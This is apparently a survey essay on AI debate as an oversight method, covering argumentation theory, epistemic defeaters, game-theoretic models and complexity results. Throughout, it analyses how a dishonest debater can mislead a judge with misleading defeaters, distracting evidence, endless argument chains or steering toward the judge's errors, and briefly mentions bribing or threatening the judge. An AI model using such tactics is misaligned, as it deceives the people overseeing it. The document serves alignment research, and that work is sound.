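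Each standard has a matching dialogue game. A proponent opens with the argument under test, an opponent attacks it, and the two take turns. The argument passes if the proponent can win whatever the opponent does. An argument passes the grounded game exactly when it belongs to the grounded extension, and the preferred game exactly when it belongs to at least one preferred extension. Prakken sets out the rules of both games, in which a player with no legal move loses.

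| | Grounded game | Preferred game |
|---|---|---|
| What the proponent may play | An argument that attacks the opponent's last one, which must not attack it back | Any argument that attacks the opponent's last one, except an argument the opponent has used |
| What the opponent may attack | The proponent's last argument | Any earlier argument of the proponent's |
| Repeating one's own arguments | Only the opponent may | Only the proponent may, within one line of dispute |
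| Turning the proponent's own argument against the proponent | No special effect | The opponent wins at once |
| A dispute that never ends | Nobody wins, so the argument doesn't pass | The proponent wins |

In the Nixon example, the rule on repetition decides who wins, even though both games use the same information about Nixon. The proponent argues that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the opponent answers that he was not, because he was a Republican. The proponent's only possible reply is to repeat the Quaker argument. The grounded game forbids this, so the proponent loses. The preferred game allows it but forbids the opponent from repeating the Republican argument, so the proponent wins.

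Prakken adds that letting the proponent repeat arguments in the grounded game wouldn't change which arguments pass. It would only let some disputes continue forever, and the proponent wouldn't win those. So the repetition rules partly settle whether an unfinished dispute counts for or against the claim.

A designer must make the same choice for the endless chain. No claim in the chain passes the grounded game, but every claim passes the preferred game, and so does its attacker. A designer who wants to block dangerous proposals would naturally choose the cautious grounded rule, much as Prakken thinks a criminal court must when it decides on guilt. But if every argument has a defeater, the system would never approve anything, so it would be safe in a sense but nobody would want to use it.

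### What a single line of argument hides

AI debate usually shows the judge one line of argument. In the passport example, one debater might recommend Bali (*d*), the other might say a passport won't arrive in time (*c*), the first might reply that there is a passport in the drawer (*a*), and the second might say that it is in the safe instead (*b*). A judge who treats this as a finite chain concludes that *b* stands, *a* falls, *c* stands and *d* falls. By the generous standard, the judge is wrong to reject *d*, because *d* is in both preferred extensions.

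The judge has missed the arrow from *b* to *c*. The debater who says that the passport is in the safe has conceded that there is a passport, which defeats that debater's own objection. The other debater has a strong incentive to point this out. The judge would surely follow the point about the passport, but might not follow a similar point about two long technical arguments. In the universal-defeater case, the opponent also has a convincing answer to it.

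Winning the preferred game doesn't distinguish *d* from *a* and *b* either, because they win it too. To see the difference, the judge has to run a separate game on *c*. If the proponent opens with *c* and the opponent attacks with *a*, the proponent can only reply with *b*, and the opponent then uses *b* to attack *c* and wins. So *d*, unlike *a* and *b*, has no attacker that anyone can defend. That alone wouldn't protect *d*, because an argument that nobody can defend may still block others, as the self-attacking remark does. But every preferred extension contains *a* or *b*, and both attack *c*, so *d* is protected. The third pattern can therefore help a judge who explores several lines and notices when an argument from one bears on another, but it does little for a judge who reads a single exchange from start to finish.

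Prakken reports a result by Wu that reduces the exploration somewhat. If one preferred game runs until nobody has a legal move left and the proponent wins it, the proponent could have won every such game, because the opponent was free to go back and try every attack. The judge therefore doesn't have to study every possible game. But a complete game can still be enormous, or infinite in the case of the endless chain. The judge also has to get the arrows right. Twenty arguments have 380 possible arrows between them, and a clever debater only needs the judge to get a few of them wrong.

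### Attacking the conclusion or the reason

Dung's arrows represent all attacks in the same way, but epistemologists distinguish them by how they work. They mostly use "defeater" for anything that makes a belief lose its good standing, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes, whether or not anyone has presented it to a judge.

John Pollock, one of the founders of this field, explains in *Justification and Defeat* that some reasons are conclusive, because they logically entail their conclusions, while others only create a presumption that further information can overturn. For example, if a wall looks red, that is a good but not conclusive reason to think it is red. If the person who painted it says it is white, that is a **rebutting** defeater, a reason to deny the conclusion. If someone points out that a red lamp is shining on the wall, that is an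 **undercutting** defeater. The wall may still be red, but its appearance no longer supports that conclusion.

Undercutting defeaters seem the more worrying kind for AI debate because they take so little work to make. A debater who wants to rebut a chemical prediction has to offer some chemistry, but one who wants to undercut it can say that the experts have a financial interest, or that the argument is too long for the judge to have checked properly. These objections fit almost any argument, and they are often true. If every good argument does have a convincing defeater, it may well be one of a few such general-purpose undercutters.

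Such remarks can mislead a judge who responds sensibly to them. *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic* (2021) describes Joanna, who judges some people rude after several personal encounters with them. She has reason to suspect herself of an implicit bias, but she is one of the unusual people who don't have it, and her judgement was sound. She can't know that, so the doubt seems as serious to her as it would to someone who was biased.

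A judge could try to handle such conflicts with rules. Knoks compares two ways of understanding a rule such as "believe what you perceive". It may contain hidden exceptions, or it may mean only that perception counts in favour of a belief, so that other reasons can outweigh it. He states both views precisely and shows that they are, in a clear sense, equivalent. On either view, the judge still needs to know which exceptions apply or how much each reason weighs, which is what a debater with a false defeater will argue about.

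### Why knowledge survives a lie

Philosophers once widely took knowledge to be justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published cases where a belief is justified but true only by luck. *Defeasibility and gettierization* retells a case of this type. A student called Linus tells Dr. Lamb that he owns a Lamborghini, and he has the title, the keys and the car as evidence. She concludes that one of her students owns a Lamborghini. Suppose Linus is deceiving her, but another student, whom she has never suspected of owning one, does. Her conclusion is true and her evidence is good, yet most philosophers would say that she doesn't know it.

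Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson suggested in 1969 that knowledge is justified true belief with no defeater. Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson's "Knowledge: Undefeated JTB"* distinguishes defeaters from overriders. An overrider is something the person knows about that stops the belief from being justified. A defeater is a fact that would become an overrider if the person knew about it. Dr. Lamb is unaware that Linus doesn't own the car, so her belief is still justified. But that fact is a defeater, so her belief isn't knowledge.

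But some facts would shake a person's confidence for no good reason. In Lehrer and Paxson's example, the narrator sees Tom Grabit, whom he knows well, hide a library book under his coat and leave. Unknown to the narrator, Tom's mother has said that Tom was thousands of miles away that day and that his identical twin was in the library. The narrator would lose confidence if he learned that she had said this. But she is a compulsive liar, there is no twin, and Tom took the book. Lehrer and Paxson conclude that the narrator knows Tom took it.

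They get this result by counting a fact as a defeater only if the person is justified in believing the opposite. Dr. Lamb is justified in believing that Linus owns the car, so the fact that he doesn't defeats her justification. The narrator has no opinion about what Mrs. Grabit has been saying, so Mrs. Grabit's testimony doesn't defeat his.

Peter Klein's account is more useful here. He calls a defeater misleading if it works only by making something false seem plausible. Mrs. Grabit's testimony threatens the narrator's belief only by suggesting that Tom has a twin, and he doesn't. The fact that Linus doesn't own the car isn't misleading, because it works as a defeater without making anything false seem plausible. By the same test, Alice's passport objection is misleading when the trip is two months away. Her statement that the judge has no passport turns the judge against Bali only by suggesting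 that there isn't time to get one. Checking the statement for accuracy wouldn't reveal this problem, because the statement is true.

Philosophers have a strong reason to hold that people can still know things despite misleading defeaters. For almost any belief, there is some fact that would make the person who holds it doubt it if they learned of it, such as a misprint in a reference book, a faulty instrument or a stranger's lie. If every such fact destroyed knowledge, hardly anyone would know anything. Epistemologists therefore face a problem quite like that of a debate in which every argument can be defeated, and they respond by asking whether a defeater depends on a falsehood.

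### Why a judge cannot apply the test

That response relies on what is actually true. Anyone telling the story of Tom Grabit can state that he has no twin, and it follows that Mrs. Grabit's testimony is misleading. A judge who hears her testimony has to decide whether the twin exists before dismissing it as misleading, but that is the question the two sides are arguing about. People usually learn that a defeater was misleading after the lie has been exposed, when they no longer need the test.

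Lehrer and Paxson's narrator is also luckier than a judge, because he never hears the testimony. If he had heard it without knowing that Mrs. Grabit was lying, it would have been an overrider and his belief would no longer have been justified. *Defeasible Knowledge*, an Oxford dissertation, examines the idea that people can lose knowledge by receiving misleading evidence, and notes that they often do when the evidence is strong. A debater's job is to find the statements that would change the judge's mind and present them. This is valuable when the defeaters are true, but when they are misleading, the judge loses the protection of not having heard them.

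Gilbert Harman's 1973 version of the story is closer to AI debate. A library detective sees Tom steal the book and testifies to a Judicial Council. After the detective leaves, Tom's mother invents the twin, and the council believes her. Philosophers have mostly asked how this affects the detective's knowledge. The judge in an AI debate is in the council's position, because both must rely on what others say about something they didn't see. Even a sensible council could get this wrong, since believing the mother may be reasonable if nobody tells it that she lies.

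The detective could reply that the mother is a compulsive liar. For a philosopher, that restores the case against Tom and ends the matter, because no further fact undermines it. But in front of the council, the mother can answer that the detective has held a grudge against the family for years. If that persuades the council too, the exchange continues like the endless chain, even though one side has told the truth throughout. A researcher who already knew that Tom was an only child could mark where the transcript went wrong, but could not have worked that out from the council's reactions.

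## Game-theoretic models of when debate tracks the truth

The council could base its decision only on two stories and its own reactions to them. Game theory gives an exact condition under which a judge in that position is no more accurate than a coin flip, whatever rule the judge follows.

### When the verdict carries no information

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely to be true. One debater argues for A and the other for B. Both know which answer is true, have limited time and turns, and care only about winning. The judge follows a fixed rule that turns any finished debate into a probability of choosing A.

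1. The debater for A wants that probability to be high and the debater for B wants it to be low, so the game is zero-sum.
2. Every equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game gives a player the same average score, which game theorists call the value of the game. Here the value amounts to a single probability *v* that the judge chooses A.
3. Suppose the debaters can make the same statements, at the same cost, and get the same reactions from the judge whichever answer is true. They then play the same game in both cases, so *v* is the same in both.
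4. The judge is right with probability *v* if A is true and 1 − *v* if B is true. The average is ½*v* + ½(1 − *v*) = ½.

A verdict for A is therefore no evidence for A, because it is equally likely whether or not A is correct. A judge who always picks A is as accurate as one who carefully studies every transcript.

The proof depends on zero-sum scoring. In other games, debaters might settle on one equilibrium when A is true and a different one when B is true, which is how Demski's honest equilibrium would work. Zero-sum debaters might also argue differently depending on which answer is true, if two ways of arguing score equally well, and a researcher could learn something from the difference. But changing the judge's rule to use that difference creates a new game, which also has a single value, and accuracy is 50% again.

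Letting the debaters choose their own answers doesn't help much. If *v* is above one half, both will name A whatever the truth is. If *v* is exactly one half, every choice scores the same, so telling the truth and lying are both equilibria. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium gives correct answers to almost all questions, and this game fails that standard. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has the stricter aim of making honesty each debater's best choice whatever the other does.

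A debate can also reach a stable conclusion when there is no truth to find. Chung and Duggan (2019), in *A Formal Theory of Democratic Deliberation*, model two people with opposite preferences over a set of political positions, where each available argument ranks the positions from best to worst. Chung and Duggan prove that debate ends at the same compromise wherever it starts. But no position in the model is true or false. The compromise depends on the two people's preferences and on how the arguments rank the positions.

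For a verdict to carry information, the truth has to make a difference in at least one of three places:

- **What the debaters can say.** A debater may be unable to produce a document that doesn't exist.
- **What it costs.** A false objection may take longer to find than a true one, or more turns to defend.
- **How the judge reacts.** A real flaw may convince the judge more often than an invented one.

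Shah's worst case rules out all three, but the existence of a defeater for every argument does not by itself do so, as an example from Heckett and Conitzer illustrates. In it, three statements beat one another in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, so each has a defeater. The truth determines which statement each debater can make, and the debater on the right side always gets the one that beats the opponent's. If the wrong side has rock, the right side has paper, and neither has the scissors that would defeat paper. A judge who follows the usual rules of the game is therefore right every time.

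### Witnesses with something to gain

Economists have studied similar games since the early 1980s, usually with a salesman or a lobbyist in place of an AI system. In *Cognition, Argumentation, and Informed Choice*, Hafer and Landa (2018) divide this work by whether the listener can verify what the speaker says.

Talk that is free and unverifiable is called "cheap talk". Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled it in 1982 with one informed speaker and one listener who acts on the message. The speaker reveals less as their interests diverge, and nothing once they diverge far enough. Cheap talk is therefore informative only when the speaker and listener share some interest. If zero-sum debaters want opposite verdicts whatever the truth is, they share no such interest with the judge, so cheap talk gives the 50% result. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies a less hostile case, with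 several AI advisers that may share some goals.

The result is very different when speakers have evidence that nobody can fake. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) recounts a 1981 finding known as "unraveling", in which a speaker who can prove the facts ends up revealing all of them. Suppose sellers can prove the quality of their goods. The seller with the best goods proves it. The next best then has to do the same, or buyers will assume its goods are no better than the rest, and so on. This works if buyers treat silence as a sign of low quality.

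Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that even a naive listener can reach the right decision if two parties have opposed interests, know all the facts and can prove them. Whenever the listener is about to make a mistake, one of the parties stands to lose from it and can prove the missing fact. This is probably the best case for debate that economics offers, because competition between the parties makes up for the listener's naivety. The result requires that only true claims can be proved and that the listener has time to hear the proofs.

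Barton Lipman and Duane Seppi showed in 1995 that much less proof can be enough. Nobody has to be able to prove the whole truth, as long as someone with a reason to object can refute each false claim. The listener can then believe a claim until someone refutes it. But a refutation in their model is stronger than a defeater, because it exists only if the claim is false. The model therefore assumes that true claims can't be refuted, and Shah's objection removes that assumption.

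Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein asked in 2001 which rules a listener with little time should set. Imagine that five experts each support one of two debaters. The judge wants to side with the majority but can hear only two experts, while the debaters know what all five think. The first debater calls a supporter. The second debater wins by calling a supporter of their own from a list that depends on whom the first debater called. A rule of the kind Glazer and Rubinstein studied looks like this:

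| Expert the first debater calls | Experts the second debater may answer with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

The experts' opinions can form 32 patterns, and this rule gives the wrong verdict in only three of them. The first debater wrongly wins when only experts 1 and 2, or only experts 3 and 4, support them, and wrongly loses when only experts 1, 3 and 5 do. If every pattern is equally likely, the judge is right about 91% of the time after hearing at most two of the five experts. Every opening has a possible answer on the list, so every argument has a potential defeater. The rule works because debaters can only call experts who agree with them. Hearing the second debater improves accuracy only slightly, since the best rule for a single debater who may call two experts gives the wrong verdict in four patterns.

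### Feature debate

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a model specifically for AI debate. The model generalises the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, in which two programs took turns revealing pixels.

In a "feature debate", the world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The answer to the question is also between 0 and 1 and depends on some of the features. Both debaters know the whole list. They name their answers at the same time, then each reveals one feature per round for *N* rounds. A coin flip decides who goes first. The judge starts with correct beliefs about how likely each possible world is and updates them correctly on each revealed feature. A debater's score is the distance between the opponent's answer and the judge's final belief, minus the distance between the debater's own answer and that belief.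 If the judge ends at 0.7 and the debaters answered 0.8 and 0.3, their scores are +0.3 and −0.3.

The judge's one weakness is treating each revealed feature as if nobody had selected it. Hafer and Landa call people who reason like this "Watsonians", after Dr Watson, who saw nothing significant in the dog that didn't bark. In their example, Jill leans against abortion rights and hears one of the most thoughtful critics of abortion, but no argument persuades her. She should become more favourable to abortion rights, since those were the best arguments the critics could offer, but a Watsonian would miss this. In their model, a lone speaker always prefers to stay silent in front of listeners who would draw that inference and to speak in front of Watsonians, so shrewd listeners may hear less.

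A long enough feature debate gets the answer right even with a Watsonian judge. *N* rounds are enough if the answer depends on at most *N* features (Kovařík and Carey, Proposition 9). Either debater alone could reveal all the relevant features, so neither can gain by naming a wrong answer.

The guarantee disappears if the answer depends on one more feature. With *N* + 1 relevant features, the error can be 1, the maximum, in the worst world and can average ½ across worlds (Proposition 10). Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause problems for debate.

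**Unfair questions** take more work to answer correctly than incorrectly. Suppose the question is whether a machine passed all five of its safety checks, and it did. An honest debater has to reveal five passes, while the opponent can talk about anything else. With four rounds, one check stays hidden, so a judge who thinks each check is as likely to fail as to pass ends up 50% confident that the machine passed them all. Kovařík and Carey get an error of 1 by letting each feature take any value from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood and asking whether all of them are exactly 1. The judge gives that a probability of zero until the last feature is revealed.

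In an **unstable debate**, the judge keeps changing sides. Suppose there are four features, each of which is 1 with prior probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. All four are actually 1. The question is whether the number of ones is odd, so the correct answer is no.

| Ones revealed so far | The total is odd if the hidden features contain | Judge's belief that it is odd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | an odd number of ones among four | 0.04 |
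| 1 | an even number of ones among three | 0.97 |
| 2 | an odd number of ones among two | 0.02 |
| 3 | no one in the last place | 0.99 |
| 4 | (nothing is hidden) | 0 |

After learning three of the four relevant facts, the judge is 99% sure of the wrong answer, even though nobody has lied and the judge has calculated correctly. The first and third revelations are true but act as false defeaters, like Alice's passport objection when the trip is two months away.

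This example is also very rare if the judge's starting beliefs are right, since four ones will come up once in 100 million worlds. But if the judge thinks ones are rare when they are common, the judge will change sides like this in most debates.

**Distracting evidence** wastes the honest debater's turns. Kovařík and Carey take a question and add an unlikely problem that would make the answer 0 and an equally unlikely fix that would cancel the problem. The two hardly affect the judge's belief until someone mentions them. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the belief falls to 0, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. Some problems may take several turns to explain away. If the question has five relevant features and three such problems, each needing four replies, the honest debater needs 17 turns instead of five, while the dishonest debater uses three.

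In this example, every attack on the correct answer has a good reply, so the correct answer would survive an unlimited debate. It loses a limited one because replies take longer than attacks. Assuming that some good arguments eventually survive every attack is therefore not enough to ensure that the correct answer wins a debate of realistic length.

### When the order of arguments doesn't matter

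Debate tracks the truth better when each fact is independent evidence, as when a shopper weighs the pros and cons of a car. Each fact then multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, whatever the judge has already heard, so the order of the facts makes no difference. (Kovařík and Carey add logarithms of the odds, which is equivalent.) Each debater reveals the strongest facts on their side.

Suppose the judge starts at even odds. Three favourable facts multiply the claim's odds by 8, 4 and 2, and two opposing facts divide them by 4 and 2. In two rounds, one debater reveals the 8 and the 4, and the other reveals both opposing facts. Whoever goes first, the final odds are 32 to 8, a probability of 80%. With all five facts, the odds would be 64 to 8, or about 89%. The judge's estimate is somewhat too low because one favourable fact is still hidden, but revealing one fact can't change which side another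 fact supports.

Independent evidence also lets the judge stop the debate early. If the debaters reveal their strongest facts first, neither side's next fact can be stronger than its previous one, so the judge can stop once the losing debater has too few turns left to catch up.

Kovařík and Carey give another guarantee for cases where some features matter much more than others. Suppose the debaters reveal one binary digit of a feature at a time, and each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before. The error after *N* rounds is at most *L*/2<sup>√*N*</sup>, with √*N* rounded down, where *L* is a limit on how much the answer can vary. After 25 rounds, the error is at most *L*/32. The debaters can leave details out as long as those details are minor.

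### Swapping the speakers

In a feature debate, the debater who speaks second in each round has the last-word advantage, though it may be zero. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest testing a debate by rerunning it with the speaking order reversed. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth.

Two outcomes a distance δ apart can't both be less than δ/2 from the true answer, so at least one is wrong by δ/2 or more.

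The question about odd and even numbers fails the test badly. Suppose there is only one round. If the second speaker wants the judge to say "odd", they make sure that exactly one relevant feature is revealed, and the judge's belief in "odd" ends at 0.97. If the second speaker wants "even", the first speaker's best defence is to reveal something irrelevant, the second does the same, and the belief stays at 0.04. The gap is 0.93, so one of the two outcomes must be wrong by at least 0.46, and the worse one is in fact wrong by 0.97.

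The test is appealing because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) studied AI debates on subjective questions, which have no answer key, and found a significant advantage for the second speaker. This shows that something besides the arguments' content was affecting the verdicts, though it doesn't show which verdicts were bad.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. In the worst version of the safety-check question, the judge ends at 0 in either order, although the true answer is 1. If each feature in the odd-or-even question is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge stays at ½ until every relevant feature has been revealed, so the order again makes no difference and the error is ½. Independent evidence can also pass the test and still mislead. Suppose that twenty facts each double a claim's odds and two facts each divide them by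 eight. After two rounds the odds are 4 to 64, and the judge gives the claim a 6% chance in either order. With all the evidence, the odds would be more than 16,000 to 1 in its favour, but the debate ends before the other eighteen supporting facts are revealed.

Kovařík and Carey note that real debates may also favour the first speaker, because first impressions persist. This could cancel the advantage of speaking last and hide a problem the test would otherwise detect.

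### What feature debate leaves out

The largest omission from feature debate is lying, since debaters can only make true claims about features. Kovařík and Carey leave lies out because an opponent would point out a false claim, the judge would check it, and the liar would be penalized. That is reasonable for pixels, but it excludes much of the dispute between Demski and Shah, which is about statements that the judge cannot check so easily.

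The debaters also don't make high-level claims. Saying that a brown patch is a dog's ear would save a debater a lot of time, but it would also commit them to that claim when the opponent replies that the patch is a cat's collar. Kovařík and Carey expect such commitments to favour whoever is telling the truth, because a true account is easier to keep consistent. They may be right, but it is also easier to lie with a claim the judge can't check directly than with a pixel.

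The judge in the basic model has accurate starting beliefs, and Kovařík and Carey suggest studying one who does not. When the evidence is independent, a wrong starting belief biases the judge by a fixed amount, which enough facts can overcome, but on questions like the odd-or-even one it can make every intermediate judgement wrong. They also mention debaters who bribe or threaten the judge, or who find something like a software bug in human reasoning, which would let them win without an argument.

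### Newer models

Heckett and Conitzer still assume that the truth limits what debaters can say, but in their model both sides always have something to say. In their main example, a politician wants to know whether minimum-wage increases have tended to go with higher or lower productivity. There have been 40 increases, of which 32 point one way and 8 the other, but the politician doesn't know which way the 32 point. Two economists with opposite biases know all 40 cases, and each submits four, which the politician checks.

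Both economists can always find four examples, so the politician learns nothing from the examples themselves. The politician therefore announces an arbitrary preference in advance, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more examples to choose from is more likely to have some that fit. An economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 different sets of four, while one with eight can form only 70. Heckett and Conitzer prove that some rule of this kind picks the better-supported economist at least 99.99% of the time, if the economists know each other's examples.

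If they don't, the politician can rank all the possible submissions at random and favour whichever economist submits the higher-ranked one. When the right side has *m* options and the wrong side has *n*, the wrong side wins with probability *n*/(*m* + *n*). This probability is 1 in 101 with 10,000 options against 100, and one half with equal numbers, the same as in the short proof.

This is a clever way to get information from a debate in which both sides always have an argument, but it works only if being right gives a debater more options. Debaters that can write a convincing objection to anything may have as many options on one side as on the other. Counting precedents also ignores how good they are. The full rule for the wage example is a table with about 65 million rows and as many columns, so it is more a proof of what is possible than a practical procedure.

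*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) comes closer to modelling debates in free text, because its debaters can always find evidence for any answer. The truth matters only through how the judge reacts to that evidence. Each piece adds 1 to the judge's score for the answer it supports if that answer is false, and 1 + λ if it is true, where λ is a small number that may be negative. Two debaters name their answers in turn, and if they disagree, they argue for a fixed number of rounds.

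Both debaters name the true answer if λ is positive and the false answer if λ is negative, even if they would slightly prefer the judge to believe the other one. A very small λ is enough, but the debate has to be long. If the judge starts out 90% sure of the wrong answer and λ is 0.01, the debate must be able to run for 220 rounds before the judge considers the true answer equally likely.

This sharp result depends on having two debaters, a judge who adds up evidence without noise, and a constant λ. With three debaters, the majority answer wins regardless of λ, so debaters who slightly prefer the judge to be wrong will all lie. Still, the two-debater case is a useful warning that a judge who finds the truth even slightly harder to believe could make debate reliably wrong.

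All these models assume that the debaters already know how the judge will react. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that debaters have to learn this during training. In their model, debaters face a series of questions and see only the judge's verdict after each debate, not the true answer. In some cases the paper constructs, competing debaters can't learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters learn to do so after a fixed number of mistakes.

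They also let the judge be wrong in *k* of the debates. For any constant *d* above 1, they construct a problem that the best learner can learn with *d* mistakes when every verdict is correct, but *k* wrong verdicts force at least on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer each time, *k* wrong labels eventually lead to little more than *k* mistakes. These are worst cases, and real training may produce fewer mistakes. But in such a case, a false defeater that wins one debate can lead to wrong answers in several others.

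## Debate protocols that assume some good arguments cannot be defeated

The strongest mathematical guarantees for debate assume that the defence of a true answer eventually reduces to a claim small enough for the judge to check without error. An opponent can raise as many objections as the rules allow, but none succeeds in the end, which rules out Shah's worst case.

### A short debate about a long calculation

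Irving and colleagues proved the first of these guarantees in 2018. They replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They put no limit on the debaters' abilities and asked which yes-or-no questions the program could settle by judging their debates.

Without debaters, the program can settle only what it can work out by itself, a class of questions known as P. One debater who offers evidence extends this to NP, where every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. For example, it is hard to find a short route through 50 cities, but anyone can add up the distances once somebody proposes one. Adding an opponent extends the range again, because the first debater now needs a statement that survives every possible reply. Longer debates repeat the pattern. If *H* is the judge,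 *q* is the question and *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the statements, the debater arguing for "yes" can force a win exactly when

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

In words, the first debater has an opening such that, whatever the opponent replies, the first debater has an answer, and so on until the judge says yes. Complexity theorists already knew that formulas like this can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. So optimal debate with a fast judge can settle every question in PSPACE, if longer questions get suitably longer debates. One such question is who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

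Irving and colleagues illustrate the result with an example about counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice has to say how many primes are below 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but she says seven.

1. Alice splits her total into four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the three.
2. She splits the three into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the two.
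3. She splits the two into one from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob disputes the one from 14 to 15.
4. She says that 14 isn't prime and 15 is. Bob disputes 15.
5. The judge checks 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

The judge had to check only a few additions and one number. For the 1,048,576 numbers below 2<sup>20</sup>, 20 splits would be enough. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have ended at a true claim whichever ranges he disputed. The same halving works for a long simulation without randomness, where the debaters narrow their dispute to a single time step.

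### What happens if the judge makes one mistake

False defeaters do no harm in this game because nobody asks the judge to react to them. Bob may sound convincing when he says a range is wrong, but only the last check counts, and the theorem assumes the judge always gets that check right.

Suppose the judge makes the easy mistake of thinking that 91, which is 7 × 13, is prime. There are 82,025 primes below 2<sup>20</sup>. If Alice gives that number, Bob can keep disputing whichever range contains 91 until only 91 is left. Alice truthfully says that it isn't prime, the judge disagrees, and she loses. If she says 82,026 instead and attributes the extra prime to 91, she wins. Perfect players will therefore give a total that is wrong by only one. But if the question is whether the number of primes is odd, the judge's single mistake reverses the answer.

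A judge who is usually right may therefore not be good enough. Suppose the defence of a true answer rests on 1,000 small claims, all true, and the judge wrongly rejects 1% of them. An opponent who disputes claims at random wins about 1% of the time, but one who knows the judge's weaknesses can steer the debate to one of the ten or so mistakes and win every time. The honest debater may have another defence that avoids all of these mistakes, so the assumption only has to hold for some good arguments. But the rules of the prime-counting game allow Alice no other defence.

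Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only". They also point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. A debate has to end with something that neither side can fake.

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski objected that the PSPACE result requires the judge to accept a debater's claim about an enormous calculation until somebody disproves it, which makes sense only if at least one debater is honest. He wanted a judge who could give an honest opinion of each statement throughout training, including early on, when both debaters might be lying. He suggested that with a fallible judge, the debate's extra turns go towards correcting the judge's errors instead of answering harder questions.

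### Shah's proof for a finite tree

Shah gave a similar guarantee for human judges in the discussion under Demski's post. His proof assumes that every correct answer has a finite tree of smaller questions and answers supporting it. The judge can check the answers at the tips of the branches directly. Higher up, the judge can see that each answer follows from the ones below it, and never accepts a wrong answer when the ones below it are right. If the debate can go on for as long as necessary, an honest first debater always wins:

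1. The honest debater states the answer and the smaller answers that support it.
2. The opponent either concedes or disputes one of the smaller answers.
3. The honest debater treats the disputed answer as the new question and defends it in the same way.
4. Each dispute moves the debate one level down the tree. Since the tree is finite, the debate eventually reaches a tip, where the judge checks the claim and finds for the honest debater.

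Honesty always wins for the first debater, so it is an equilibrium strategy. If the debaters speak simultaneously, the same strategy wins at least half the time. No strategy can guarantee more than that in a symmetric zero-sum game, so honesty is an equilibrium strategy there too.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't answer Shah's own objection about the case where every argument can be defeated. If every tip of a tree passes the judge's check, the tree is already an argument with no convincing defeater. Assuming that every correct answer has such a tree is considerably stronger than assuming that some good arguments can't be defeated.

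### An opponent who builds a different tree

Demski noticed that step 2 limits what the opponent can do. In an ordinary debate, the opponent can offer a rival argument instead of attacking any part of the honest one.

In his example, somebody asks what 2 + 2 is. The honest debater says 4, because 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. The opponent says 5, because 2 + 3 = 6, and 2 + 2 must be one less than that. The honest debater asks which of the three steps is wrong. The opponent doesn't know, says the honest argument may be too large to examine, and asks which step of its own argument is wrong.

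If the honest debater disputes 2 + 3 = 6, the opponent can defend it in the same way, by claiming that 2 + 4 = 7, then defending that by claiming that 2 + 5 = 8, and so on. Each claim follows from the next. All of them are false, but the argument never reaches a final claim that the judge could check and find false. Any judge can do these sums without the debate, but the same trick could work on a question where the judge can't check the answer independently.

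Demski accepted Shah's proof if the rules force the debate to continue on the honest debater's claims. He also accepted it for a debate with no time limit in which the judge penalises anyone who keeps dodging questions. The honest debater could then ask how long the opponent's argument is and expose a contradiction. But in a debate of limited but unknown length, the opponent can answer with a number too large for anyone to explore.

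Shah preferred rules that require each debater to present an argument and object to the other's. Demski pointed out that under the rules Shah had in mind, the dishonest debater could still make the debate continue on their own endless argument. Shah replied that the debaters could explore both arguments in parallel, using twice the resources. That seems a good fix for this particular problem, and Demski agreed that it wouldn't be hard to arrange.

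### Arguments that end in time

The rules Shah preferred come from *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI's debate research in late 2019. In each round, each debater supports their position with two to four short claims and objects to the other's argument. A debater can accept or challenge an objection. The next round is about one of the challenged objections, and the judge's decision on the last round settles the whole debate.

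Elizabeth Barnes answered the worry about endless arguments by appealing to the limit on the number of rounds. If a debate can go at most *D* levels deep, an answer whose tree of supporting claims ends within *D* levels will beat any answer whose tree doesn't. The debater with the finite tree can reach claims that the judge can check, while the other runs out of rounds still relying on an unsupported claim. If each claim rests on two smaller ones, 20 levels are enough for about a million claims at the bottom of the tree.

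This doesn't help if the debaters know something that no argument of that depth can establish. Barnes accepted that they would then have no incentive to be honest. Shah likewise thought that, whatever the limit, some questions presumably have no tree that fits within it.

Barnes thought cross-examination could remove the limit on depth. It lets a debater question a saved copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has been said since, so the opponent can't adjust an earlier statement to suit the latest dispute. Each debater in effect commits to a whole tree of claims, and the other can point to its weakest claim or to a branch that never ends. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long.

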